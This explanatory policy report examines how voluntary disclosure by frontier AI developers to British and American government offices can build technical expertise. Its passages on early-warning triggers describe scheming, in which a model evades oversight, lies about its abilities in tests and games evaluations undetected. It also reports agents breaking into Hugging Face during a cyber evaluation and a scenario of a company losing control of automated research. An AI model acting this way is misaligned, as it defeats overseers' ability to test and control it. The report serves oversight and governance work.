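# Voluntary disclosure by AI developers to government as a source of technical expertise

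## What voluntary disclosure to government is and how it is meant to build expertise

A voluntary disclosure arrangement is an agreement or practice in which an AI developer gives a government body information about its models, or access to them, that no law requires it to give. The most important developers are frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. In the United States and Britain these are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They may share documents, such as test results or figures for the computing power used to develop a model. They may also grant pre-deployment access, which lets government staff examine a model before the public can use it.

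Governments hope that voluntary disclosure will warn them of dangerous capabilities and build their technical capacity. Technical capacity is a government's own ability to understand, test and forecast advanced AI, including the people, tools, computing power, data and retained knowledge this requires. It should stay useful for longer than a warning about one model, which goes out of date when the next model comes out. However, an office can receive a great deal of information without gaining technical capacity.

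A developer that publishes its own safety test results is also disclosing voluntarily, but because anyone can read them, it has to leave out whatever might help a competitor or an attacker. Haven's *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (2024) cites OpenAI's system cards, which describe the safety testing behind each launch, as an example of voluntary publication. Companies can also share safety findings with each other, though competition law and concerns about intellectual property limit this. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government suggested its new institute as a trusted intermediary. Legal reporting duties differ because companies cannot decline them. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to share safety data on advanced systems with the federal government, but President Trump repealed it within hours of taking office, according to Broadband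 Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The line between voluntary and required disclosure is less clear in practice, because a company may volunteer information that it expects a legislature to demand otherwise.

### What a developer knows and a ministry does not

The argument for these arrangements starts from an information asymmetry, in that a developer knows more about its models than the government does. For example, OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra on general release in mid-November 2026, but a developer in OpenAI's position would have known some things about the model in August, three months earlier.

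A developer training a new model would already have budgeted for the computing power. It would know how many chips the training needed, what kind they were, where they were and how long they would run. It would also have benchmark scores from the work so far, and would know which dangerous abilities its staff had tested for, what they had found and what protections were in place during testing. Mulani and Whittlestone listed roughly this information in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* (2023) and pointed out that developers already hold most of it, because they need it to plan or sell a model. A ministry with no disclosure arrangement has only press reports and whatever the developer has chosen to publish about its previous model.

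On 1 December Britain's AI Security Institute announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken through a simulated company network in just over five hours without human help, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It was the hardest cyberattack test the institute had yet built. The attack cost about 50 dollars in AI usage, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public one had stricter protections. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, still told organisations to disconnect every system that doesn't need the internet and to take old systems offline.

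In the same week, many online services of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people in Britain, were down for a fifth day after an AI-assisted attack. The government had not said who was behind it. Whichever model the attackers used, a ministry needs a long time to retire an old benefits system, so a warning in August is more useful to it than one in December.

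Release dates may even understate the gap. According to Inc. Russia's account of *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which the institute's directors wrote on 29 November (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and some of those models may never go on sale. A government that waits for the launch would learn about them very late or never.

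### The two offices and a short history

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, was soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, and became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed "Safety" to "Security" on 14 February 2025. (The OECD's policy database wrongly dates the change to January.) In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he tied the new name to risks such as weapons development, cyberattack and fraud, and dropped bias and freedom of speech from the institute's concerns. The institute does research and testing, but it does not regulate or take responsibility for release decisions. It also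 has no legal power to make a company share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) stress in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

The American counterpart is part of the Department of Commerce and developed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute following the 2023 executive order. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and joint research, MeriTalk reported. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By then, Trump had told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to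 Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. The US centre, as it is called here under all three names, had no permanent statutory basis when it signed its latest agreements in May 2026. Its place in government has also become less certain. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

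The arrangements date to 12 June 2023, when Sunak announced in *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the British government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. A week later, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) observed that outsiders could not say what data the companies had in mind. Leading developers also made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration that year. According to Haven, by June 2024, a year after the speech, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had followed through in Britain, while OpenAI had shared models after launch and it remained uncertain whether it had shared any before. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had told Politico that April that testing before release was a nice idea but very hard to carry out.

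The first American agreements, dated 29 August 2024, were memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as giving the institute access to major new models before and after public release. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding.

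The arrangements continued after the change of president. On 5 May 2026 the US centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the older ones to suit the new administration's priorities. Every major American frontier developer was then taking part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The AI Security Institute announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day. In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

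Britain's access to new models depended heavily on Washington. According to a Telegraph report of 11 October, cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute before release, then withdrew the request. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately commented.

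### The GovAI proposal of 2023

In the week of Sunak's speech, Mulani and Whittlestone published a plan for making the pledge useful to government. It appeared on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, but represented only their own views. They doubted that early access alone would give the government thorough or long-range foresight, and proposed a voluntary pilot in which developers would report regularly to the Office for Artificial Intelligence, then the government's AI policy unit.

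The plan followed three rounds of interviews. The first was with AI policy researchers, including people at GovAI and at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank. The second was with officials from across Whitehall: the Office for Artificial Intelligence, the Government Office for Science, the Foreign Office, the competition authority and the culture and digital department. The third was with staff at frontier developers. That breadth counts in the plan's favour, but the post does not link any part of the plan to a particular group of interviewees, so readers cannot tell how much of it the developers found acceptable. GovAI also offered to help with secondments, which gave it a modest interest in the outcome.

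The central document would be a "training run report", which developers would fill in for the few new models that used unusually large amounts of computing power or had unusually general abilities. Half of the report would cover capability: the intended uses, the benchmark results, and a full account of the company's evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. These would include tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or weapon design. The other half would cover computing power, including the number of operations, the training time, and the type, quantity, location and suppliers of the chips. The company would send a first version before training began and fuller ones during training, before release and after it. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted at least a month's notice before training and again before release.

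They said clearly that letting officials try the finished model could not replace these reports. Some of the reported results would come from tests that the government had neither the staff nor the skill to run. Officials also cannot learn some facts, such as the computing budget, by using a model. And reports can arrive before the model is finished, while there is still time to act.

Two of the benefits they named directly concern the Office's capacity: in-house expertise in frontier AI and working relationships with UK-based developers. They also expected the findings to be useful elsewhere in government. Standards bodies could use them to define legal categories of model, regulators to write better guidance, and security advisers to plan for misuse and accidents.

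Mulani and Whittlestone were most concerned about leaks and perverse incentives. A leaked report could give a rival a commercial advantage or show a criminal what to exploit, so only a few trusted staff would see unredacted versions, under a protocol agreed by both sides. The incentive problem is harder to solve, since a company that passes every test result to the government has a reason to avoid tests that might go badly. Mulani and Whittlestone suggested assurances about how the government would use the information, and possibly some protection from liability. They also warned that mandatory or duplicate requests might lower the quality of the information companies sent, so they wanted one office to make all the requests.

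That autumn, the UK government set up a new institute instead of the pilot. The institute's founding paper put evaluating models first among its three functions, research second and information exchange third. In the same paper, ministers conceded that developers had no clear channel for sharing information with government, a gap the pilot would have filled. Britain has since relied mainly on testing.

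### Four routes from disclosure to capacity

The GovAI paper assumes that a steady supply of information would produce expertise, but it does not explain how. The sources and the record since 2023 suggest four mechanisms, each of which can fail independently of the others.

The simplest way disclosure builds expertise is by giving government staff current material to learn from. Public sources have become a poor substitute. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it declined to disclose the computing power and design details that developers had until recently published with their large models. An analyst who sees this information for several models in a row can begin to work out how training inputs affect the resulting models and to make forecasts. A full list of a developer's evaluations also shows what the company's specialists worry about and what they have not tested.

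The letter of November 2026 contains material of this kind, including two figures that a civil servant with a good general education in machine learning would not have guessed. The UK institute had drawn on data from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Inc. Russia, the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work in 26% of the company's research tasks in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing AI agents whose daily output matched nearly six eight-hour working days, up from about half a day at the start of the year.

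Staff can build expertise by reading disclosures only if the material arrives while it is still current and covers models in internal use as well as those planned for release. They also need some way to check it. The letter acknowledges that many of its statistics rest on the developers' own internal estimates, and an office that relies on such estimates learns how the company sees itself. Secrecy also limits how widely expertise can spread, because only people cleared to read the reports can learn from them.

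Government evaluators also learn to test models by running tests, and this process is better documented. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it reduced-safeguard versions, with some or all refusals and filters removed, so that testers could measure the models' underlying capabilities. Evaluators from other parts of government could take part through a group of specialists from several agencies that CAISI convenes, so staff outside CAISI could gain practice too. Running a test teaches people things that documents cannot, such as that the instructions were ambiguous, that the model needed different tools to show its full ability, or that the task was far too easy.

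The UK institute learned a lesson of the last kind from the test that GPT-6.2 Astra solved. Its staff had spent five months designing, building and securing the exercise, called Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. They had expected to use it for months. "It was solved the first time we used it," the institute wrote, as quoted by The Jakarta Post. An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, also completed it.

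A test that both OpenAI models complete is little help in judging which is stronger, but the institute learned things from those five months that no company report would have given it in the same form. It watched the models carry out original security research on their own, which it had not seen before, and found that it had misjudged how long a hard test would last. It also plans to run further tests on other companies' models. The network had no human defenders, so the result cannot show how well the same attack would work against a company with an alert security team.

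To build expertise this way, the office's staff need access to the model itself, with safeguards reduced, early enough to run a test, find its flaws and run a better one. They also need to write the tests themselves, because staff who only administer a contractor's test learn only how to administer it. Finally, they need to repeat the process with successive models.

Repeated contact should also teach people on each side whom to call when something goes wrong. If a developer discovers on a Saturday that its model has got into a hospital's network, formal correspondence will be too slow, but an official who has worked with its security team on several evaluations will already have some idea of who knows what. The 2023 founding paper provided for secondments from companies partly to build such relationships. There is little direct evidence that this works, since such calls seldom become public.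 One partial illustration is that the UK institute's findings on GPT-6.2 Astra reached the prime minister before he spoke on the subject on 30 November, a day ahead of publication. This shows that the testers can get information to the top of government, but not how well communication from the company to the testers would work in an emergency.

Contacts are personal, so they depend on people staying in their posts. The American record of keeping directors is poor. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, who had reached the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, left in February 2025, as CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role* reported. In April 2026 Collin Burns, who had worked at both companies, lost the directorship after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of the parent agency took over as acting director, according to The Financial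 Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. A company's head of security might have had to get to know four directors in two years. Staff below the director may well have maintained working contacts, but an emergency call usually requires a decision, so the person who takes it needs authority as well as a relationship with the caller. Contacts also depend on relations between governments. If the American request of 2026 had stood, the British side would have kept the telephone numbers but lost the regular work that made them useful.

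Finally, an office can learn from voluntary reports which facts a later law should require. After two years of receiving them, it knows which fields its analysts used, which ones companies filled with boilerplate, and which questions were missing, whereas a legislature that writes reporting rules from scratch tends to ask for what sounds important. Mulani and Whittlestone had this use of voluntary reports in mind when they suggested that reported figures for computing power and capability could help define legal categories of model. The UK institute has taken a step in that direction. Inc. Russia reported that the institute planned in late 2026 to publish draft voluntary standards for monitoring frontier models, for openness about automated research and for risk management.

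For voluntary disclosure to inform legislation, somebody has to record what proved useful, and the government office that receives the information needs both permission and a channel to tell those who draft laws. Permission is difficult because the assurances that persuade a company to share, such as a promise that officials will use the information only for research, may forbid using it to improve the law. Companies may also disclose less if they expect a statute modelled on their own disclosures. The companies that volunteer are not a random sample, so a rule that fits five large, cooperative American companies could fit a small or hostile one badly, and the office will have no experience with companies of those kinds.

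### An office that cannot read what it receives

All four mechanisms depend on the recipient understanding the material, a point critics of voluntary disclosure have made from the start. Haven asked in 2024 whether the US centre, then less than a year old, could interpret the models that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to share, given that leading researchers in private companies could earn close to a million dollars a year. An office that cannot understand a report learns nothing from it and may end up worse off, because the file can still leak and ministers may believe that someone has looked into the matter.

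According to the GovAI plan, one advantage of written reports is that they would contain results from tests the government could not run itself. But officials who could not have run a test are poorly placed to judge its results. If a company reports that a model failed a bioweapons evaluation, they cannot easily tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or the company's testers stopped too soon. The UK government acknowledged the general problem in 2023, when it wrote that governments and outside parties had no way to verify the results of tests inside the companies.

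Nobody becomes expert in current frontier models without working on them, so a government office that postpones access until it has the expertise will wait indefinitely. Access may also help with recruitment, since few other employers can let researchers work with unreleased models from several competing companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the UK institute with drawing top technical talent into government at salaries below the private sector's, which is consistent with access helping recruitment but doesn't prove it.

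The reply holds for an office with a few capable people who need practice, but not for an office with none. A government therefore needs a small technical core before it makes its first substantial request. According to the GovAI paper, a policy manager and two subject experts would be enough for a pilot. Whether or not that number is right, the plan does include staff to read the reports. The first requests should be limited to what those people can check or at least question. Access to models is most useful once the staff have their own tests to run, and advice on legislation can wait until the office has some experience.

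Britain came fairly close to this sequence. The companies made their pledges only two months after the taskforce's launch, but the taskforce had a research team by the time the institute opened in November 2023, and that team became the institute's first staff. The US centre reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic within a year of its founding, while Haven was still describing the recruitment of AI and testing experts as critical work to be done. A government starting now would do well to check which of its employees could have written the report it wants before it asks a developer for anything.

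## Deciding what information to ask for, and when

A small office should request only what its staff can check or question, which may be less than a developer is willing to send. It must also decide how specific its questions should be. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, pointed out that specific rules give companies certainty but go out of date quickly and can encourage box-ticking. They were writing about regulation, but specific voluntary requests have the same weakness. If the office requests scores on one named test, it may soon receive only near-perfect marks. A safer approach is to fix the subjects, such as cyber capability, and let the office change the tests as models improve.

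### Eight kinds of information

The office should first ask for evaluation results. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an overview of current methods by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers test mainly for capabilities that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or mount advanced cyberattacks, and for some kinds of autonomous behaviour. The office needs the method as well as the score, since a model that fails a hacking task on one attempt with no tools may pass with a command line and fifty attempts. For biology, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers describe the size and skills of the testing team and any extra training or tools they gave the model. A bad result could hurt the company's reputation or be used in a lawsuit, and a detailed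 one could show an attacker what is possible. Interpreting the results takes someone who has built evaluations and someone who knows the subject, because a machine-learning engineer usually can't judge, as a virologist can, whether a laboratory question was hard.

Developers can report figures for computing power much earlier, because they have to secure the chips before they have a model. The total number of operations in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can do per second, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. For example, a hypothetical 90-day run on 50,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and reaching 40% of that speed, would use about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. That is above the 10²⁶ threshold for reporting in President Biden's 2023 order. An analyst can use such figures to tell whether a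 developer is scaling up and roughly when its next model will be ready. A competitor could learn the same things, along with the company's budget and suppliers.

Inferring capability from information about operations is harder. According to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, people outside the companies have a poor understanding of how better data, better training methods, more reinforcement learning (training by reward) and sheer size each contribute to progress. The office therefore needs to know how the company divided its computing power between initial training and later reinforcement learning, and needs an analyst who understands why that division matters.

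A capability forecast is the developer's own prediction of what a model will be able to do. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, suggested adding such predictions to what the US government required at the time. Forecasts are useful because the office can check them later, provided they come with a date and a probability. One simple way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the predicted event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happened, a company that gave it a 20% chance scores 0.64, and one that gave it 70% scores 0.09. After several models, the office knows how far to trust each company's forecasts. The developer risks embarrassment, and a leaked forecast could influence investors. The office needs mostly statistical skills, plus enough technical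 knowledge to reject a prediction too vague to score, such as "significantly better at coding".

Information about safeguards covers how the developer trains a model to behave, blocks misuse and watches for trouble. A good format for it is the safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Nuclear power and aviation already use safety cases. A safety case shows the office what the company is relying on, so if the whole argument depends on one filter, an official can ask what happens when it fails. However, a precise description of the filter would also help anyone trying to get round it. Reviewers need experience of attacking safeguards, and it helps to include someone from an older safety-critical industry, who will notice a missing step in the argument even when the subject is unfamiliar.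 An inexperienced reviewer may find a safety case convincing just because it is well written.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its owner's restrictions. The Institute for Progress (IFP, 2025), an American think tank, told the US government that developers invest too little in security against state-backed hackers, because a company that spent enough would risk falling behind its rivals. An office that knows how well a company protects its weights can judge whether a dangerous model might soon be stolen. But disclosure is risky for the developer, because Kolt and colleagues' cybersecurity list includes known vulnerabilities in the software used for training, which an attacker would value more than almost anything else the developer discloses. A national cyber agency has the engineers to assess these vulnerabilities,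 so the AI office may need only the agency's conclusion.

The questions are different for models used only inside the company: which tasks employees delegate to them, what systems they can reach and who checks their work. Developers can answer these questions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an independent research organisation, access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, the text the models generate while working through a problem. The companies also shared non-public information about capabilities, internal use, monitoring and the pace of progress. They might have been more guarded with a ministry, but the pilot at least shows that such information exists in a usable form. Sharing it can reveal a company's research lead and working methods. To interpret it, the office needs someone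 who knows how AI research groups work and can tell a measured productivity gain from an optimistic guess.

Incident reports show how safeguards fail in practice. Kolt and colleagues count near misses (events that could have caused harm but didn't) as incidents, along with injuries, damage to infrastructure and security breaches. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation. METR's *Featured Research* page lists an investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in that incident. Those three topics are more useful in an incident report than the date and the number of machines affected, because they help testers design an evaluation that would catch the same behaviour. The reader should also be able to reconstruct events from computer logs. Reporting exposes a company to bad publicity and legal claims,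 and companies and government need to agree on what counts as a near miss, or one company will report everything and another nothing.

Access to the model itself lets the office examine what the company never tested. It also requires the most from the office, which must supply evaluation engineers, computing power and a secure place to work. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called for regulators to require that outside auditors be allowed to inspect a model's internal workings ("white-box" access) and to train the model further. Deeper access lets an office learn more, but it also increases the developer's losses if the office's security fails. A new office will probably benefit more from ordinary access, with enough time to use it well, than from white-box access that nobody on its staff can use.

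### Who receives what

An office that holds this information must also decide who may see it. Kolt and colleagues sorted the information into three groups with different recipients. Three of the ten co-authors did the work at Google DeepMind, which gave them a close view of what developers know and may also have made them more sensitive to commercial concerns.

The first group of information covers development and deployment: training methods, computing power, data, upcoming training runs and expected uses. Only government receives it. Officials use it to see where the technology is going, set priorities for regulation and acquire the resources they need. The second group covers risks and harms, including test results, incidents and evidence of dangerous capabilities. The third covers mitigations, both technical safeguards and a company's internal rules. Government, other participating developers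 and independent experts receive the second and third groups.

Each recipient uses the same report differently. If a developer discovers that its model has a new biological capability, national security officials can propose further evaluations. Other developers can revise their safety policies, emergency plans or checks on customers. Experts from universities and civil society can advise officials on what the finding means and what the next report should contain. Developers receive information only if they contribute some. This rule gives them a reason to join and stops a company from learning about its competitors' failures while hiding its own.

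The groups overlap, as Kolt and colleagues admit. A new technique for making a model follow instructions is a safeguard, but it may also make the model more useful. Information about the technique would go to competitors if it were classed as a mitigation, but would stay with government if it were classed as development. The developer will prefer the second classification, and the office will have to decide case by case. A company could also leave its name out of reports that go to other developers, although its choice of tests may identify it.

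Kolt and colleagues expect a government recipient to have secure information handling, technical competence, independence, and the resources and legal authority to respond. Pistillo and Stix (2024), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argue in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* that AI safety institutes should receive the information, partly because most of them are not regulators, so companies can speak to them more freely. This conflicts with the requirement for legal authority. Both arguments have force, but a single office can hardly hear from companies in confidence and also enforce rules against them. Governments can have one body review the information and give another the power to act on it, as long as the two agree beforehand what kinds of finding they must share.

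In their plan, Kolt and colleagues ask for the code and data behind safety evaluations along with the results. This detail is easily missed, but it may be the plan's most important one for building expertise. With the code, an official can rerun a company's test, change one condition and see whether the result changes.

### Four moments for disclosure

Kolt and colleagues left open whether reports should be due a set number of days before or after release, or when a model crosses a threshold of capability or risk. The choice matters because the office gets quite different things from disclosure at each of the four main moments.

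Before training, the company can share only its plans, including the size of the run, the expected capabilities and the likely completion date. This gives the office months to build suitable tests or find a biologist, but plans change and are commercially sensitive. During training, the company can test saved intermediate versions of the model. These tests provide the first real evidence of its capabilities while there is still time to strengthen safeguards, but they can understate what the model will be able to do with further training and better tools.

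The evidence is fullest just before release, when the office can examine something close to the final model with its safeguards in place. By then, however, the company has a launch date and will be reluctant to move it. After release, the office sees how people use the model, which safeguards they defeat, and what new tools add to its abilities. Disclosure at this stage comes too late to prevent the first harms, but it is the only way to find out whether the earlier predictions were right.

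Developers should already have information to share at most of these points. Company safety policies typically provide for evaluations during training, before deployment and after it, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. But Pistillo and Stix reviewed the main voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024 and found that none required developers to share information about dangerous capabilities before deployment. Developers may also publish safety information only after deployment. OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card on 8 August 2024, twelve weeks after making the model available on 14 May.

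Suppose a developer settles a model's design in January and releases the model in September. An office that first sees it in August is studying decisions made seven months earlier, and the company may well have begun work on a successor. The office may also learn that a score on cyber tasks rose from 40% to 70%, but not whether the gain came from more computing power, better data or new tools. Those explanations lead to different forecasts. If the gain came from computing power, the size of the next planned run helps predict further gains. If it came from a new training method, another company might achieve the same gain with far fewer chips. Even after seeing ten models this way, the office would have very little idea how the next one will perform.

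Release is also a weak trigger for reporting because, as the UK institute's directors warned, a company can use a model for months without releasing it. In one of Wasil and colleagues' emergency scenarios, which are planning exercises and not predictions, a company uses a model to automate its own research until it loses control of the process. In another, a foreign state steals a model's weights while the developer is still working on safeguards. Both happen before the public has heard of the model, so a report timed to the launch would come too late. Only the third scenario, in which people remove the protections from a published model and use it to design biological weapons, begins with a release.

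A better trigger for reporting an internal model is the first day employees can use it for real work. The company should report again if it gives the model much wider permissions, such as the ability to start large experiments without a person's approval. Developers try out new versions constantly and can't report every one, so the request can be limited to models that are clearly more capable than the last one the office examined.

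### Early-warning capabilities as a trigger

Pistillo and Stix proposed a trigger based on what a model can do. They start from a dangerous capability and ask which simpler skills a model must have first. They call these "precursory capabilities" and give the example of a thief emptying a vault. The thief must be able to see or feel the vault and hold the tools, then have good hand-eye coordination, and then know locksmithing.

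To apply the idea, developers would arrange the skills in zones according to how they depend on each other. The zones lead up to a red line, the level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Pistillo and Stix use the example of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In the lowest zone, a model can reason about itself and achieve goals. Higher up, it can reason that others oversee it, and then that it would need to evade their oversight. Next, it can pursue goals covertly and lie about its abilities in tests, and then do so under strong oversight. In the last zone, it can game evaluations without anyone noticing.

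The developer would report each skill to an AI safety institute as soon as its pre-release evaluations detected it. The zone would determine how widely the information could be shared. A finding far from the red line would need only modest protection, but one close to it might be classified and restricted to people with security clearance and a need to know, even within the company. Institutes would also alert foreign counterparts that could protect the information. They could leave out sensitive details and pass on only what the recipient needed to act.

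The proposal directly addresses lateness, and it would replace the different lists in developers' own policies with a common one. However, today's leading models can already reason about themselves and achieve goals, so the lowest zones would trigger a report for every new model, and the office would learn nothing from those reports. The list has to start with the first skill that earlier models lacked, and someone has to keep revising it. A model may also reach a dangerous capability by an unexpected route, without first acquiring the skills on the list.

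Scheming is also an awkward example because once a model can hide its abilities in tests, the tests used to place it in a zone become less reliable. This happens in the zones nearest the red line, where the office would want other evidence, such as records of what the model did in ordinary internal work. The trigger also depends on the company running the right evaluation, since a company can't report a skill that nobody looks for. Early-warning capabilities therefore work best as an addition to fixed dates, so that the office is sure to receive some reports and gets urgent news sooner.

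### Interviews with researchers

Researchers are often the first to notice a worrying capability, and some early signs never reach a formal evaluation. Wasil and colleagues noted that the American reporting rules of 2024 did not require a company to tell the government about a worrying capability it noticed during development unless a formal safety test had revealed it. They therefore proposed that a government agency regularly interview employees at the leading developers, for instance every month at the top three to five companies.

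Officials would ask the researchers which capabilities had most impressed them, which most worried them for national security, how much AI was speeding up research, and what the company's safety plans and culture were like. The approach comes from nuclear security and aviation, where inspectors already interview staff. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) took up the proposal in the form of an international interview programme.

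Interviews are already used for related purposes. Nvidia's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), provides for interviews with engineering teams to identify early warning signs and capture the engineers' intuitive understanding of a model. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025) presents the UK institute's lessons from expert interviews on the barriers to automating most cognitive work. Neither tests what Wasil and colleagues had in mind, because Nvidia's managers are asking their own employees, and a research interview about the whole field is easier to give than a monthly account of an unreleased model.

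An interview can bring out information that a form doesn't cover. A researcher might mention that her team stopped checking the model's experimental code last month because it was nearly always right. A good interviewer would ask who made that decision, what "nearly always" meant and whether other teams had done the same. The office could learn more about internal automation from that exchange than from a page of usage figures. Interviews also require little preparation from the company and let officials get to know the people who do the work.

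Conversations with a company's employees have weaknesses. The company may choose who attends and send a lawyer along. Employees may worry about their jobs, and in a large company each knows only a small part of the work. Impressions are hard to compare between companies or over time, and a conversation can reveal trade secrets that the office doesn't need. Written reports suit facts that the office wants to compare, such as computing power, test results and numbers of incidents, and someone at the company has to sign the report. But written reports are slower, more polished and limited to the questions asked.

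An office should use both written requests and interviews, and use what it learns in the interviews to improve the requests. If three researchers at different companies mention the same change in how they work, the next written request should ask every developer about it. The office should choose at least some of the interviewees, ask a few identical questions each time and keep notes that a successor can use. At least one interviewer must have enough technical knowledge to recognise a surprising answer.

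### An illustrative request schedule

In this hypothetical schedule, a developer begins training a model on 11 January 2027, its employees start using the model on 14 June, and the company releases it on 13 September.

| Date | Item | Recipient | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027, training begins | Planned computing power, expected completion date, capability forecasts with probabilities | Computing and forecasting analysts in the AI office | Estimate the size of the advance; decide which tests to build |
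| 15 March, during training | Company test results on an intermediate version; changes to the plan | Evaluation team | Compare progress with the forecasts; replace tests that are already too easy |
| Any date, within two working days of detection | First sign of an agreed early-warning capability | Duty official in the AI office and the relevant cyber or biological agency | Decide whether to bring government testing forward |
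| Monthly from February | Interviews with three researchers, two of them chosen by the office | One technical and one policy interviewer | Find changes that the written questions miss |
| 24 May, three weeks before internal use | Planned internal tasks, permissions and monitoring; security of the weights | AI office; security details to the national cyber agency only | Identify risks of theft or unsupervised action before staff rely on the model |
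| 14 June, internal use begins | Access to the model, including a reduced-safeguard version | Evaluation team | Run the office's own tests, correct them and repeat them |
| 16 August, four weeks before release | Full evaluation results with code and methods; safety case | Evaluation team and cleared outside experts | Question weak points while the company can still fix them |
| 13 September, release | List of changes since government testing | Evaluation team | Judge which findings still apply to the public version |
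| 13 December, three months after release | Incidents, near misses and patterns of misuse | Incident analyst; a version without names to participating developers | Turn failures into new tests; warn affected agencies |
| 13 March 2028, six months after release | Forecasts set against results; updated incident list | Analysts and officials who draft standards | Score the forecasts; drop questions whose answers nobody used |

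The evaluation team has the model for thirteen weeks before release. If the company postpones the launch or decides never to sell the model, the requests up to 14 June still apply, and the dates for later ones are counted from the start of internal use. The company should report a serious incident straight away; the December entry is for the full list of incidents and for patterns that single reports don't reveal.

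A three-person office could not use everything in this table. It might begin with the January plan, the May questions about internal use and the March 2028 review, along with monthly interviews at a single company. It would not need a testing laboratory for any of these. After following one model through these steps, the staff would have forecasts to compare with results and a much better idea of what to ask about the next model.

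## Writing the agreement

Once an office knows what to ask for, it has to settle the terms with a company's lawyers. The legal form they choose determines what either side can enforce. The clauses matter more than the form for expertise, because they set what the office may keep and reuse after the model is out of date.

### Four legal forms

Most arrangements are based on a memorandum of understanding, a signed statement of what the parties intend to do. It is usually not legally binding, so either party can stop cooperating without breaking the law, and the government can't sue if the company never provides a model. The company can't sue under the memorandum if an official leaks its test results, so the parties also need a binding nondisclosure agreement if secrecy matters.

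American federal laboratories can also sign a cooperative research and development agreement, which Congress created in 1986. The laboratory contributes staff, equipment or facilities but no money, while the company may also contribute money. The agreement binds both sides and settles who owns any inventions. It also allows the laboratory to withhold commercially sensitive results of the joint work from the public for up to five years. Such an agreement suits an office and a developer that want to build tests together, but they have to describe the research in advance, which is difficult when they don't know what the next model will do.

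A government can also buy access under an ordinary contract, which gives it a legal claim if the company doesn't deliver. But the office then has to follow purchasing rules and pay for the access. Developers' standard terms also usually forbid customers from trying to get around a model's safeguards. Testers need to do this, so the contract has to allow it.

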